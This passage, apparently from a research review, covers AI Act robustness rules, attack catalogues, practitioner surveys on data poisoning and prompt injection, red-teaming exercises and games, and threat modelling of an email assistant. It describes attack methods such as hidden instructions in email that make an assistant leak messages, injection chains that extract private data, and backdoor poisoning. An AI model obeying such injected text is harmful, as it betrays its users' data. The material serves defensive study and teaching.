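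The lack of a standard affects some companies more than others. Most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance whether or not a standard exists. Some makers of regulated products may do so only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the high-risk requirements. Otherwise they must pay an outside body to do the assessment.

### Should catalogues have legal force?

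A legislator could bypass the standards and require companies to defend against every attack in ATLAS or the OWASP list. This would end the dispute about whether prompt injection counts, and engineers and lawyers would use the same names for attacks. It would also be quick, since the catalogues already exist.

The main objection is that the law would stay fixed while the subject keeps changing, and the history of Article 15 supports this. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before prompt injection had a name, and the high-risk rules will first apply more than six years later. Article 15 lists attacks from an earlier period, when researchers worked mostly on classifiers.

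The law could avoid this by always referring to the latest edition, but then MITRE's staff and contributors, including security vendors, would in effect write binding rules every month. Companies would also struggle to comply with a text that changed faster than they could test their systems, and OWASP's habit of reusing numbers would make old compliance documents hard to read. The more basic problem is that a catalogue contains no test for whether a defence is good enough, so making ATLAS binding would require a provider to deal with AML.T0051 without specifying how many successful attacks are too many.

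A list of attacks fixed in law goes out of date, which is a serious problem if the law covers only the listed attacks and a much smaller one if they are examples of a general duty. Article 15(5) probably still covers the malicious CV, because its first sentence doesn't depend on the attacks named after it. The Omnibus could have made the duty clearer, with almost no downside, by adding prompt injection as another example.

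A law could also use catalogues without making their contents binding. It could require each provider to check its system against a named, dated edition before every major release, record which attacks apply and publish how it tested them. The provider of the CV tool could decide that Rowhammer attacks were irrelevant and give a reason, but it would have to report its results for indirect injection. Some companies would treat this as a form to fill in, but an authority could still compare the recorded tests with the product, and the general duty would still apply to attacks that no catalogue had listed yet.

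## What do practitioners know about these threats?

In studies from about 2019 to 2023, most practitioners knew little about attacks on machine learning, and few had seen one. They worried more about ordinary security problems such as phishing. Most of this research came before language models were in wide use, so it is best read as a record of what practitioners knew then. It is much more informative about data poisoning than about prompt injection.

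### Poisoning topped the first list

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), all from Microsoft, interviewed staff at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. They spoke to a machine learning developer and a security staff member at each one, though in some places one person did both jobs. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 were in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare. The sample did not include start-ups.

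Five of the 28 claimed a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a satisfactory answer about their tools, 22 lacked the right ones to secure their systems. (The paper's introduction gives 25 of 28, probably by mistake.) Six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst named targeted phishing and malware as the top threats and said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic".

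The interviewers also went through a list of eleven attacks and asked which one would affect the organisation most. Ten organisations chose poisoning, six chose model stealing and four chose backdoored models. The published votes add up to 29, although each of the 28 organisations had only one vote.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning ranked high in the answers because people remembered Tay, Microsoft's corrupted chatbot. One financial technology company feared that a similar attack could make its system recommend unsuitable products. If they are right, one famous incident influenced the answers more than any estimate of how often poisoning happens. Practitioners had no catalogue of these attacks to consult at the time. The paper proposed adding attacks on machine learning to MITRE's ATT&CK, and work on ATLAS began the same year.

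Concern was low partly because many security analysts wrongly thought that popular machine learning libraries were already secure against these attacks. They probably thought this because they expected large companies to have tested the libraries. One organisation that bought machine learning as a service expected its supplier to handle the problem.

### Attacks on the model or on the computer?

A person can know the name of an attack and still misunderstand how it works. To study this, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*. Each participant described a project, drew its parts on a digital whiteboard and marked where someone might attack it. The interviewers then described specific attacks and asked how they might apply to the project. The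 paper dates the interviews to 2019 but attributes their remote format to Covid-19, so 2020 is more likely.

The main finding was that participants did not clearly distinguish attacks on the model from ordinary security threats. One of them, thinking aloud about poisoning, said that the only way to install a backdoor in the company's models would be through Python modules (reusable pieces of code) that already contained one. But poisoned training examples can plant a backdoor without any malicious code. Someone with this understanding would check the company's software packages but might never check its data.

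The confusion is understandable, because "backdoor" has long meant a hidden way into ordinary software, like the one in the compression tool xz, and the interviewers had introduced the word themselves. A malicious package is also a real threat to a machine learning system, but the participant mistakenly thought it was the only way in.

Participants still treated ordinary security threats and attacks on models differently. Thirteen of the 15 mentioned an ordinary defence such as passwords or encryption. Eight mentioned something that makes attacks on a model harder, but often used it for another reason. Three, for instance, had people involved in the model's work but didn't think of this as a defence. Some companies may therefore have been better protected than their staff realised.

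Seven participants doubted that a real attacker would have the motive or ability to attack their model, and four considered the problem somebody else's responsibility. One participant, whose company let people upload images, dismissed poisoning because the company had not seen much of it. This is a weak reason, since successful poisoning can be hard to detect.

Bieringer and colleagues note that researchers mostly study a single model in isolation, whereas many participants described a whole workflow, sometimes with several models. The participants' approach is better for understanding the email assistant, where the theft depends on the connection between the model and the mail tool.

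With only 15 people, the study can show that these misunderstandings exist but not how common they are. It also provides little evidence about large companies; two multinationals refused to take part after assessing the risks.

### How many have seen an attack?

In 2021, Franziska Boenisch and colleagues tried to measure awareness with a numerical score. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports that awareness was low among the 83 participants, although *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of participants as 72. Bieringer and colleagues point out that the score combines machine learning security with privacy and ordinary security, so a low score doesn't show which of these subjects the participants knew least about.

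In their own survey, Grosse and colleagues put 32 questions to 139 practitioners, mostly at organisations in the United States and Europe. About 82% reported knowledge of machine learning, but only 29% reported knowledge of adversarial machine learning. The survey asked whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems, and 24 people (17.3%) said yes. Their descriptions were very different from one another:

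| What the respondent described | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Misleading input to a trained model (evasion) | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| A data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| An ordinary attack, such as a botnet or theft of computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Only five people, or 3.6% of the sample, described an attack on machine learning, and even this may be an overcount. Two of the three evasion reports concerned image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. The third described people sending spam to a recruitment system to work out the best strategy for their job search, which is similar to hiding an instruction in a CV.

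One of the two poisoning reports was vague. The other described employees of a partner company who labelled training data, felt threatened by automation, and either delayed or sabotaged the work. Of these actions, only deliberate mislabelling would count as poisoning. That leaves about three plausible attacks among 139 people.

These figures don't give a rate of attack. The respondents were volunteers, and some who declined said they knew too little or had never come across the subject. Respondents could also report only attacks that somebody had noticed. Some incidents came up elsewhere in the survey. One respondent, asked about a different attack, described users who tested comments to find out what would trigger a spam filter and shared the results.

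Grosse and colleagues asked about the most pressing security challenges before their survey named any attacks. They counted seven mentions of poisoning and three of evasion, compared with 35 of ordinary security problems and 52 of data problems such as leaks. Poisoning had come first when Kumar's team asked people to choose from a list. Whether poisoning looks like a leading worry or a minor one can therefore depend on whether people choose from a list or answer an open question.

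Later in the survey, respondents rated the relevance of several attacks, including a made-up one in which altered training data deleted the model after training. They rated it clearly lower than the real attacks, so they were not simply agreeing with everything, but some still called it highly relevant.

People who knew about adversarial machine learning rated the real attacks as more relevant. This could mean that learning about the attacks makes people worry, or that worried people learn about them. Respondents who had experienced a circumvention were no more concerned about particular attacks than other respondents, but their organisations had more defences.

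### What outsiders can reach

Missing knowledge is the usual explanation for companies' lack of defences. In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) used interviews to look for the reasons. Kakkad and colleagues report that the study had 21 participants and that a key obstacle was lack of exposure to the attacks and related tools. The remark in the title suggests that the division of labour also matters, since a statistician may leave security to colleagues who know nothing about models.

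Low concern could also be justified if outsiders have few ways to attack. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, tested this by asking 271 practitioners what third parties could access in one of their projects. They recruited participants from April to July 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, but did not send the survey to people who said they worked only with tools of that kind. The main answers were:

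- 71.6% said that third parties could not access their training data, and 6.6% said that they could.
- 48.1% said that third parties could not query the model, and 39.5% said that they could.
- 4.7% gave third parties access to both the training data and the model's inputs, which an outsider would need in order to plant a backdoor and then trigger it.
- 48.1% took models from other organisations and fine-tuned them.

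Grosse and colleagues suggest that practitioners may show little concern because their systems are hard for attackers to reach. They also compared the survey answers with a review of 16 poisoning studies, 13 of which assumed that the attacker could change 10–30% of the training data. Respondents usually took either none or a large share of their data from public sources, so the situation that researchers studied most was rare.

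Some participants who said that their training data was inaccessible may still have been exposed to poisoning, because 42% of them took at least 1% of it from public sources. An attacker can poison such data by buying an expired web domain, without access to the company's computers. Nearly half of all participants also fine-tuned somebody else's model, which could already contain a backdoor. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge both routes and warn that the real threat may be higher, because respondents could report only the channels they knew about.

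The comparison of percentages is also dated. Souly and colleagues later found that, for language models, the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data. If this holds, taking only 1% of the data from the web gives little protection when that 1% contains millions of pages.

Practitioners' knowledge of AI security had no statistically significant link with who could access the data or the model. Restricted access is therefore not clear evidence that the people who built a system understood the attacks. Access may have been restricted for business reasons, which protects the system equally well but could end if the business changes.

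The survey also asked whether participants had experienced an attack, but the paper gives no figure. Another question asked how likely they were to notice one. Grosse and colleagues couldn't use the answers, which were spread around the middle of the scale, much as guesses would be.

### Does a security background raise concern?

In a study by Kakkad and colleagues, twelve professionals in security or machine learning completed a ten-minute online survey. The researchers conclude that concern about attacks was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. They published the study in February 2026 but recruited some of the participants at a conference in March 2023.

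Of the study's two tests on privacy, the one for education in privacy was significant and the one for work experience was not. The table identifies the tests only by question number, but the questionnaire in the appendix shows which is which and agrees with the text.

The statistics have more serious problems. What the paper calls "concern" is, according to the appendix, a rating of how relevant security is to machine learning, and people can find a subject relevant without being worried about it. The answers on security education were:

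| | Extremely relevant | Moderately relevant | Relevant, but not interdependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security education (7 people) | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| No security education (5 people) | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Kakkad and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. It assumes that education and answers are unrelated and asks how often chance alone would produce a split at least as unusual as the observed one. There are 792 ways to choose which seven of the 12 people have a security education, and 28 of them give the table above:

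28 ÷ 792 ≈ 0.035

The paper stops here and treats 0.035 as the result. But the test also has to count every other split that is equally unlikely or less likely:

(28 + 21 + 7 + 1) ÷ 792 ≈ 0.07

The usual threshold for significance is 0.05, so this result no longer passes. The same correction changes the others:

| Background | Value in the paper | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|
| Work experience in security | 0.017 | 0.80 |
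| Education in security | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Education in privacy | 0.001 | 0.73 |
| Education in machine learning | 0.056 | 0.07 |

The privacy figure also contains an arithmetic error: the formula printed in the paper gives 0.18, not 0.001. The machine learning row is less certain than the rest because the appendix labels its data with a different question number.

None of the corrected results is significant, and the contrast between education in security and in machine learning disappears because both give the same result. The direction also fits poorly with the paper's conclusion, since only one of the seven people with a security education chose "extremely relevant", compared with three of the five without. Even with correct calculations, six tests at the 0.05 level would have about a 26% chance of producing at least one false positive if they were independent. The link that Grosse and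 colleagues found between knowledge and concern among 139 people is much better evidence.

Five of the survey's 12 participants had come across security vulnerabilities, though not necessarily attacks, in machine learning projects. Seven kept up with new threats, most often through social media such as X and LinkedIn. Others read blogs, research papers or threat bulletins, and nobody mentioned capture-the-flag exercises. Kakkad and colleagues sorted the sources into six groups, none of which was for catalogues such as ATLAS. A sample of 12 is too small to show that practitioners ignore the catalogues, but it would be worth asking a larger one.

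### Has prompt injection overtaken poisoning?

Prompt injection is probably now better known than data poisoning among people who build on language models, but the evidence is indirect. The older surveys by Kumar, Grosse, Kakkad and their colleagues can't show which is better known, because the attacks they presented to participants did not include prompt injection.

The best sign of a change is OWASP's 2026 list, in which prompt injection came first in the vote and poisoning only fifth overall. But people who vote in a project on language model security presumably know more about it than the average developer. They were also ranking risks, so poisoning's low rank doesn't mean they were unaware of it.

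*Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) reports that Microsoft's security response centre calls indirect prompt injection one of the most common techniques in real incidents. OWASP's incident records suggest otherwise, but Microsoft may receive private reports that never reach a public database. Microsoft's statement is evidence of what specialists at one large vendor see, and developers elsewhere may know much less.

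Developers may also recognise the term "prompt injection" without fully understanding the threat. A developer might think of it as something a user types into a chat window, and so test the window carefully but leave incoming email unchecked. This would be the same sort of mistake as looking for backdoors only in Python modules. Before mentioning prompt injection, a useful survey would show developers the email assistant and ask them how an outsider could influence it.

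### Is low concern a mistake?

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that a company can fully understand an attack and still decide to spend its money elsewhere. It criticises earlier work for concentrating on defences within machine learning and neglecting both changes to the wider system and the manager's decision about whether a risk is acceptable.

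In their 2023 paper, Grosse and colleagues assume that a company will adopt a defence only if it costs less than the damage from the attack multiplied by the attack's likelihood. In a hypothetical example, phishing has a 10% chance of succeeding in a given year and would cost a company $200,000, while poisoning has a 0.1% chance and would cost $1 million. The expected annual losses are $20,000 from phishing and $1,000 from poisoning, so a $10,000 defence could be worth buying against phishing but not against poisoning, even though a successful poisoning attack would do five times the damage.

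In the 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked respondents why they considered poisoning irrelevant. The most common answer, with 14 mentions, was that outsiders had no access to the data. One respondent said interference was very unlikely because their organisation trained its models on clinical studies that it ran itself. Eight answers expressed doubt that an attacker would bother. Respondents who thought they were likely to become a target were also more concerned about poisoning, as one would expect if they were weighing the risk.

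However, this calculation depends on an accurate estimate of likelihood. If the true chance of poisoning in the example were 2%, the expected loss would be $20,000, the same as for phishing. People who misunderstand how an attack works, as some respondents clearly did, will struggle to estimate its likelihood. Five dismissed evasion with arguments about their training data, although evasion happens after training. The analysts in Kumar's study who trusted their libraries had not assessed the risk at all.

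The small number of known attacks doesn't settle the dispute either, because companies may not notice attacks. In the study by Bieringer and colleagues, the participant who reported attacks on real systems worked in cybersecurity. He had seen many cases of ordinary criminals, who had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning, exploiting gaps in AI systems to commit fraud.

Both explanations are therefore partly right, but they apply to different companies. The best way to tell which one applies is to check a team's stated reason against its actual system. "No one can access the training samples" is a good reason for low concern about poisoning at an organisation that collects its own clinical data and trains its own model, but a bad one for a team that downloads text from the web or fine-tunes someone else's model. For the predictive systems of the time, low concern was probably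 often right, but many of the people who reached that conclusion had not done the checks needed to justify it.

The case for low concern is much weaker for applications that read outside text. A company that lets only its staff use its email assistant could truthfully have answered in the 2023 survey that no third party can query its model, even though anyone who knows an employee's address can send the model text by email. The company might still be right not to worry much if the assistant can only write summaries, but if it can send mail, the reassurance that outsiders have no access is false.

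## How do practitioners learn by attacking systems?

Practitioners can learn a lot about prompt injection by trying it, because a language model responds to each attempt within seconds. There is good evidence that people enjoy trying these attacks and get them to work, but much less that they can then find flaws in an unfamiliar system or build a safer one. Data poisoning is harder to practise, and exercises on it seem to be rare.

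### What a red-team exercise involves

Microsoft has had a red team for AI since 2018. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe more than 80 operations that the team had carried out by October 2024. Some tested a model alone, and others tested a whole application. For the email assistant, an operation would go roughly like this:

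1. **Scoping.** The team lists the harm an attack could do and works backwards to the ways of causing it. If the assistant can send mail, stolen messages would be near the top of the list.
2. **Choosing whom to imitate.** This could be a scammer, or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident.
3. **Choosing attacks.** Testers leave out attacks that can't work on this model. For example, a small model that can't read Base64, a way of encoding text, won't follow instructions written in it.
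4. **Attacking.** Testers write some attacks by hand and use PyRIT, Microsoft's free testing tool, to generate variations and score the answers. Sending the same attack many times gives an estimate of how often it works.
5. **Writing up.** The team records the attack in a standard format.
6. **Repair.** The product's developers design the fix, and the red team may then attack again.

Bullwinkel and colleagues give their own example of an attack on an email assistant. In their format it would look like this, with the current ATLAS name for the technique:

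| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | An assistant that summarises a user's email |
| Actor | A scammer |
| Technique | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect |
| Procedure | Send the user an email with a hidden instruction, then have the assistant summarise it |
| Weakness | The model struggles to tell the developer's instructions from the user's data |
| Impact | The summary contains a malicious link, which could steal data or install malware |

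The procedure field makes this useful for teaching. A new team member could repeat the attack from a full write-up, which nobody could do from the one-sentence CVE description of EchoLeak.

### What Microsoft's testers say they learned

One of the main lessons from Microsoft's testers is that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones. Much academic research uses gradient-based attacks, which calculate how to change an input and usually need full access to the model. The testers often succeeded without them. One model usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the testers put the instructions on top of an image.

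They also learned to attack the whole system. In one operation, they used prompt injections in less common languages to discover the application's internal functions. They then used an indirect injection to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. Testing the model alone would have missed most of this attack.

Some of the flaws had little to do with AI. In a video-processing application, an outdated component let an attacker reach internal resources by uploading a malicious file. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

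This is the only one of the five case studies in which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a completed fix, and the fix was to conventional software. They also say that repeated rounds of attacks and fixes helped make Microsoft's Phi-3 models safer, but they give no before-and-after figures. Their account is therefore good evidence of how testers find flaws, but weak evidence of how much safer the products became. None of the five cases involves data poisoning.

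Other companies' red teams may work differently. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues surveyed recent exercises and research in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) and found that it was still unclear what AI red teaming means. They accept that it can be valuable, but say that treating it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". For example, one company could spend a month sending malicious email to its assistant while another spent an afternoon typing rude requests into the chat window. Both could advertise a red-team exercise, but the second company would not have learned whether an attacker could use its assistant to steal email.

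### How individual attackers learn

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) is based on interviews with 28 people who attacked language models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. The participants included professional red teamers, academics, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Most attacked models out of curiosity or for fun, and some were worried about what the models could do.

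Practitioners learned mainly from each other. Someone would post a screenshot of a successful attack on Twitter, Reddit or a chat server, and others would try it and change it. Professionals did this too. One described a team that began with an academic framework, then started over and built a new set of tools the way hobbyists on Twitter were doing.

Most participants spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack and relied heavily on intuition. One compared the work to alchemy, because people mixed things together without knowing why they worked. Some more careful participants wrote the system prompt themselves, which let them check whether the model had really revealed it. Someone attacking a commercial product may not be able to tell a real system prompt from an invented one.

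Most kept no organised record of their prompts or the results, though many thought they should. This makes it hard to learn from an attack that works only some of the time. Suppose one wording succeeds in 10% of attempts and another in 20%. If a tester tries each five times, the worse wording will do at least as well as the better one about half the time. Someone who remembers only the successes could easily misjudge which wording works better.

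One participant taught others about prompt injection in person. Someone had shown him a website that generated illustrated children's stories, and he explained how the attack would work on it. The people he told then tried it themselves, and the site produced violent pictures. Seeing this happen is probably more persuasive than a general warning. The participant didn't mention whether anyone fixed the site.

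The study recruited people who were most active in online discussions, so it can't show how well most people learn. Inie and colleagues describe another study in which 92 people tried to jailbreak models. Participants without special training could do it, and those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to succeed more often. Practice may explain this difference, but people with a talent for jailbreaking may also be the ones who take it up.

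### Games and contests

In Gandalf, a game by the AI security company Lakera, players try to make a language model reveal a password. They can check a guess immediately, so they know whether an attack worked. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) report in *Gandalf the Red* that more than a million people have played since May 2023, sending over 40 million prompts and guesses. They also released 279,000 attacks for research.

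Pfister and colleagues mainly wanted to measure defences. They argue that it is misleading to count only single attempts, because a real attacker learns from each answer and tries again. Their alternative is the attacker failure rate, the share of attackers who never succeed. A made-up example shows the difference:

- Of 100 players, 60 succeed after an average of 10 attempts each, which makes 600 attempts.
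- The other 40 give up after 20 attempts each, which makes 800.
- The success rate per attempt is 60 ÷ 1,400, or about 4%.
- The attacker failure rate is 40%, so most attackers got through.

Neither figure shows whether players improve. Attempts per success could fall from one level to the next even if nobody learned anything. If half the players need 10 attempts and half need 30, the average is 20. If the slower half then quits, the average on an equally hard second level falls to 10. To measure learning, researchers would have to follow the same players across levels of known difficulty.

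In Tensor Trust, a game researchers released in 2023, players also learn defence. Each player writes instructions meant to make a model guard an account with a secret access code. Other players try to get in without seeing the instructions or the code. They can trick the model into granting access directly or into revealing the code, which they then enter.

*What Victims Take Away* (2026) explains that players can read every attack on their own account and see whether it worked. The game's designers expected them to repair their defences and reuse successful attacks on others. Players get much better feedback than most companies do. After the email theft, for example, the developer may never find out that anything went wrong.

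*Tensor Trust* (2023) tested several strategies from the game on real applications and found that they made attacks easier to construct, even though the applications were quite different from the game. This is good evidence that the players had discovered something useful. It doesn't show that a typical player could attack real applications, because the researchers chose and adapted the strategies.

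HackAPrompt, another contest from 2023, had ten levels with different filters and prompt templates. Players almost always had to make the model produce the same fixed phrase. Inie and colleagues ask whether this goal affected the strategies people used, and it probably did. A player could become good at forcing a model to write a phrase without thinking about which tools an application has.

Later contests used more realistic targets. In LLMail-Inject, players sent messages to an email assistant to try to make it use a tool without permission. Public competitions in 2025 and 2026 also targeted agents. Players in these contests have to think about how their text reaches the model and what the model can do with it, which developers of an email assistant also need to understand.

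### A capture-the-flag experiment on poisoning

In a capture-the-flag exercise, players break into a deliberately vulnerable system to obtain a secret string, the "flag". Kakkad and colleagues built two such exercises at Carnegie Mellon University and tested them on 15 students. Fourteen had used capture-the-flag platforms before. Nine said the platforms had taught them about attacks on websites, but only one said the same of adversarial machine learning.

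In the first challenge, students typed sentences into a small program that learned to sort them into six product categories, and they received the flag when its confidence was above 80% in every category. This showed them how a model changes as it receives new data, though it wasn't really an attack.

The second challenge was a poisoning attack on a bakery's chatbot that learned from its conversations. Students had to feed it misleading text until it mistook one kind of cookie for another product. The scenario gave them access to the training data and knowledge of how the system worked. They had 15 minutes for each challenge.

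Twelve students solved the first challenge and none solved the second. About half still said that 15 minutes had been enough for the second, perhaps because they felt stuck and thought more time wouldn't help.

Kakkad and colleagues also asked students how far they agreed with four statements before and after the challenges:

| Statement | Change afterwards |
|---|---|
| Machine learning is interesting and I would like to learn more | None |
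| Capture-the-flag exercises are good for learning security | Slightly less agreement |
| They are good for learning other subjects, such as machine learning | More agreement |
| Machine learning and security are not correlated | More disagreement |

These answers are evidence of interest and opinion, but not of knowledge. Students were also asked whether the challenges had improved their knowledge of adversarial machine learning, but the paper doesn't report their answers, which would only have been self-assessments. Nobody tested what the students knew, compared them with a group that had read about poisoning instead, or checked whether they later built safer systems. The students had also volunteered as "security or CTF enthusiasts", so other developers might be less interested.

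The paper does report a statistically significant link between students' fields of study and their preference for this way of learning, with a value of 0.006. This has the same mistake as the survey of professionals by Kakkad and colleagues. The full test gives about 0.07, which isn't significant. (The formula printed in the paper doesn't give 0.006 either. It gives 0.0015.)

The experiment is still useful for designing a better one. Students might have learned something about poisoning from a challenge they failed, and a short test could measure this. For example, they could read descriptions of several systems and identify which ones an outsider could poison, and how. A student who had only learned to confuse the bakery's chatbot would probably do badly.

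Evidence on ordinary capture-the-flag exercises can be just as limited. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed a single novice, one of the two authors, as she learned to solve conventional challenges with the help of an AI agent. They found that the agent made it easier to get started, but they also cite a study in which people who used AI for programming tasks learned less about the software they were using. Red teams that use automated attack tools could similarly learn less, even as they find more flaws.

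### Why poisoning is harder to practise

Someone practising prompt injection types an attack, reads the answer and changes the wording. At 30 seconds per attempt, they can make 120 attempts in an hour. Someone practising data poisoning on a language model has to prepare data, train the model and test it with and without the trigger. If that takes two hours, they can make four attempts in a working day. They also need a model they are allowed to retrain, while prompt injection requires only access to a chatbot.

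The delay affects what people can find out. An injection tester can get a rough idea within a few hours of whether a polite request works better than a blunt one, but Souly and colleagues trained 72 models to learn how the number of poisoned documents affects an attack.

Kakkad and colleagues avoided the delay by using a small classifier that learned from users' messages. This design makes poisoning playable and is a reasonable model of what happened to Microsoft's chatbot Tay. But it leaves out the hardest parts of poisoning a large language model, such as getting documents into the training data and past the filters. It also rewards an immediate, visible error, whereas a backdoor is dangerous because the model seems normal.

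A class could practise detecting backdoors without waiting for training runs if the teacher prepared several small language models in advance and put a backdoor in half of them. Students would decide which models were safe to release, first with ordinary tests and then with access to the training data. Many would probably approve a poisoned model the first time and see for themselves why good test results aren't enough.

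Learning through attacks probably skews what practitioners know toward prompt injection, though nobody has shown this directly. The games above are all about prompts, and Microsoft's case studies include injection but not poisoning. People who learn this way will get a feel for how injection works, but their knowledge of poisoning will remain second-hand. They may know what a backdoor is without ever having seen a backdoored model pass its tests.

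OWASP's ranking doesn't prove this, however. Voters may have put prompt injection first because it is easy to try, but that ease also makes it a bigger threat. Practice isn't the only influence on which attacks people worry about. In 2020, before any of these games existed, Kumar and colleagues asked organisations which attack would affect them most, and poisoning came first.

Practice can also give people a skewed view of prompt injection. The Gandalf study by Pfister and colleagues covered only direct attacks, in which the attacker sees the model's answer. An outsider who attacks an AI assistant by email usually sees nothing unless the attack works. A developer who has only practiced on games like Gandalf might overlook incoming mail as a route of attack, or overestimate how much a real attacker can learn from failed attempts.

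### Learning from published write-ups

Practitioners with no time for contests can read about other people's attacks. In August 2025, for example, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published the "Month of AI Bugs", a series of posts on flaws in AI coding agents and other assistants.

A detailed write-up can show where the malicious text came in, what the model did with it, and which tool or permission let that cause harm. For EchoLeak, most of this was in the researchers' report and missing from the CVE record. A series covering many products also lets readers see when different companies make the same design mistake.

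Write-ups are also biased because researchers mostly publish attacks that worked. A reader may not learn that the researcher tried 50 other approaches first, or that the final one works only one time in ten. By the time a write-up appears, the vendor has often fixed the product, so the reader can't try the attack on it. The reader could instead build a small imitation of the product and change one permission at a time to see which change stops the attack.

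Sharing attacks also risks teaching the wrong people. One participant in Inie and colleagues' study had collected other people's jailbreaks in a blog post, and a reader complained that he was making them more popular. But developers read these posts too, and Inie and colleagues think many of the attacks stopped working partly because people had shared them so openly.

Popularity is a poor measure of what write-ups achieve. A post with 50 readers may have changed more products than one with 100,000, for example by leading a developer to remove an assistant's permission to send mail. To measure these effects, researchers could ask development teams which posts they had read and then look for resulting changes in their code and settings.

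### Does the skill go out of date?

The main objection to learning by attack is that models change quickly. Many of the techniques in the study by Inie and colleagues no longer worked on the most popular models when the paper came out, and participants had watched attacks stop working from one week to the next. Much of the Tensor Trust data probably describes attacks that no longer work either, since *What Victims Take Away* reports that 78% of attacks on other players were against GPT-3.5 Turbo. Nearly all the rest were against two other models of the same generation.

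One participant went further and wondered whether prompt injection had lasted only from early to late 2022, after hearing that the usual injections seemed not to work on a model from Anthropic. Later attacks on Copilot and other products show that this was wrong, but it was a natural conclusion to draw when familiar wordings failed.

Experienced testers would say that the wording of an attack is the least important part of the skill. Inie and colleagues distinguish techniques, such as a particular phrase or encoding, from broader strategies, such as presenting a forbidden request as fiction. They found that techniques often go out of date sooner than strategies. One tester, asked whether any model could be made to misbehave, said yes and couldn't recall the team ever failing.

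This confidence deserves some caution because the interview took place by early 2023, when models were much easier to attack, and because people who regularly fail at this work are less likely to keep doing it. But better models don't necessarily make the skill useless. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that larger Phi-3 models were generally better at following instructions, which they warn may also make them easier to jailbreak.

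The most durable knowledge is probably about the system around the model, because it doesn't depend on which attack phrases worked last year. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output. A tester who has learned this will look at who can send text to the email assistant, what it can read and where it can send data.

Researchers could test this by recruiting people who had practised only on older models, along with beginners of similar technical ability, and giving both groups the same unfamiliar assistant to attack. If the experienced group had mainly memorised wordings, its advantage should disappear once those wordings failed, but if it had learned how such systems break, it should still find more attacks that work, including ones that don't rely on any particular phrase.

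## Do the catalogues help a team examine its own system?

A catalogue can alert a team to a threat it would otherwise miss, and prompt injection is the best example. There is much less evidence that a team working from a catalogue finds every threat that matters in its own system. Teams can use catalogues during design for threat modelling, which means examining the design step by step to list the attacks the system is open to. Once the system is running, they can use automated tests labelled with catalogue entries.

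### Threat modelling on the email assistant

Threat modelling often starts with a data-flow diagram, which shows how information moves through a system. It has four kinds of element. For the email assistant they would be:

- external entities: the employee and the outside sender;
- data stores: the mailbox;
- processes: the assistant and the tool that sends mail;
- data flows: the arrows between these, such as the one from the mailbox to the assistant.

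The team then goes through the diagram with a list of threat types. The best-known list is Microsoft's STRIDE, named after the initials of its six categories:

| Category | A question the team might ask | A likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Could someone pose as the employee? | Require a login |
| Tampering | Could someone alter stored messages? | Restrict who can write to the mailbox |
| Repudiation | Could someone send mail and later deny it? | Keep logs |
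| Information disclosure | Could someone intercept the mail? | Encrypt the connections |
| Denial of service | Could someone flood the assistant with requests? | Limit the number of requests |
| Elevation of privilege | Could an employee gain an administrator's rights? | Check permissions |

A team could answer all six questions well and still release an assistant that forwards mail to strangers. In the email theft, the attacker writes from his own address, nobody alters his message on the way, and the assistant uses only permissions the employee already has. An experienced analyst could file the attack under elevation of privilege, because an outsider ends up using the employee's permissions. But someone who has never heard of prompt injection won't think of the attack from reading the category.

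The ATLAS entry for indirect prompt injection gives the team the missing question of where text from outsiders reaches a model and what the model can do after reading it. The team can follow the arrows on the diagram from the mailbox to the assistant and then to the tool that sends messages. It can then remove the tool or make the employee approve each message.

### Three methods on one company's system

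Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, tried methods adapted for AI on a real product. They searched a database of academic papers in June 2025 and got 337 results. They wanted papers in English, from established venues, that described a method based on a system's architecture and dealt with threats relevant to generative AI. Reading titles and abstracts left 137 papers, and reading the full texts left eight. They chose three methods from these:

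- The AI-as-a-Service framework groups a system's parts into data, models, environment and processes, and lists STRIDE-type threats for each group.
- ADMIn covers attacks on datasets, models and inputs.
- ThreatFinderAI comes with a software tool. Users draw AI-specific parts such as prompts, and the tool looks up threats in ATLAS and the OWASP AI Exchange, a guide to AI threats and defences.

The researchers wanted methods designed for generative AI that had been through a case study. Only two qualified, so they relaxed the case-study rule to add a third. The paper's text names ADMIn as the exception, but its table suggests the exception was the AI-as-a-Service framework.

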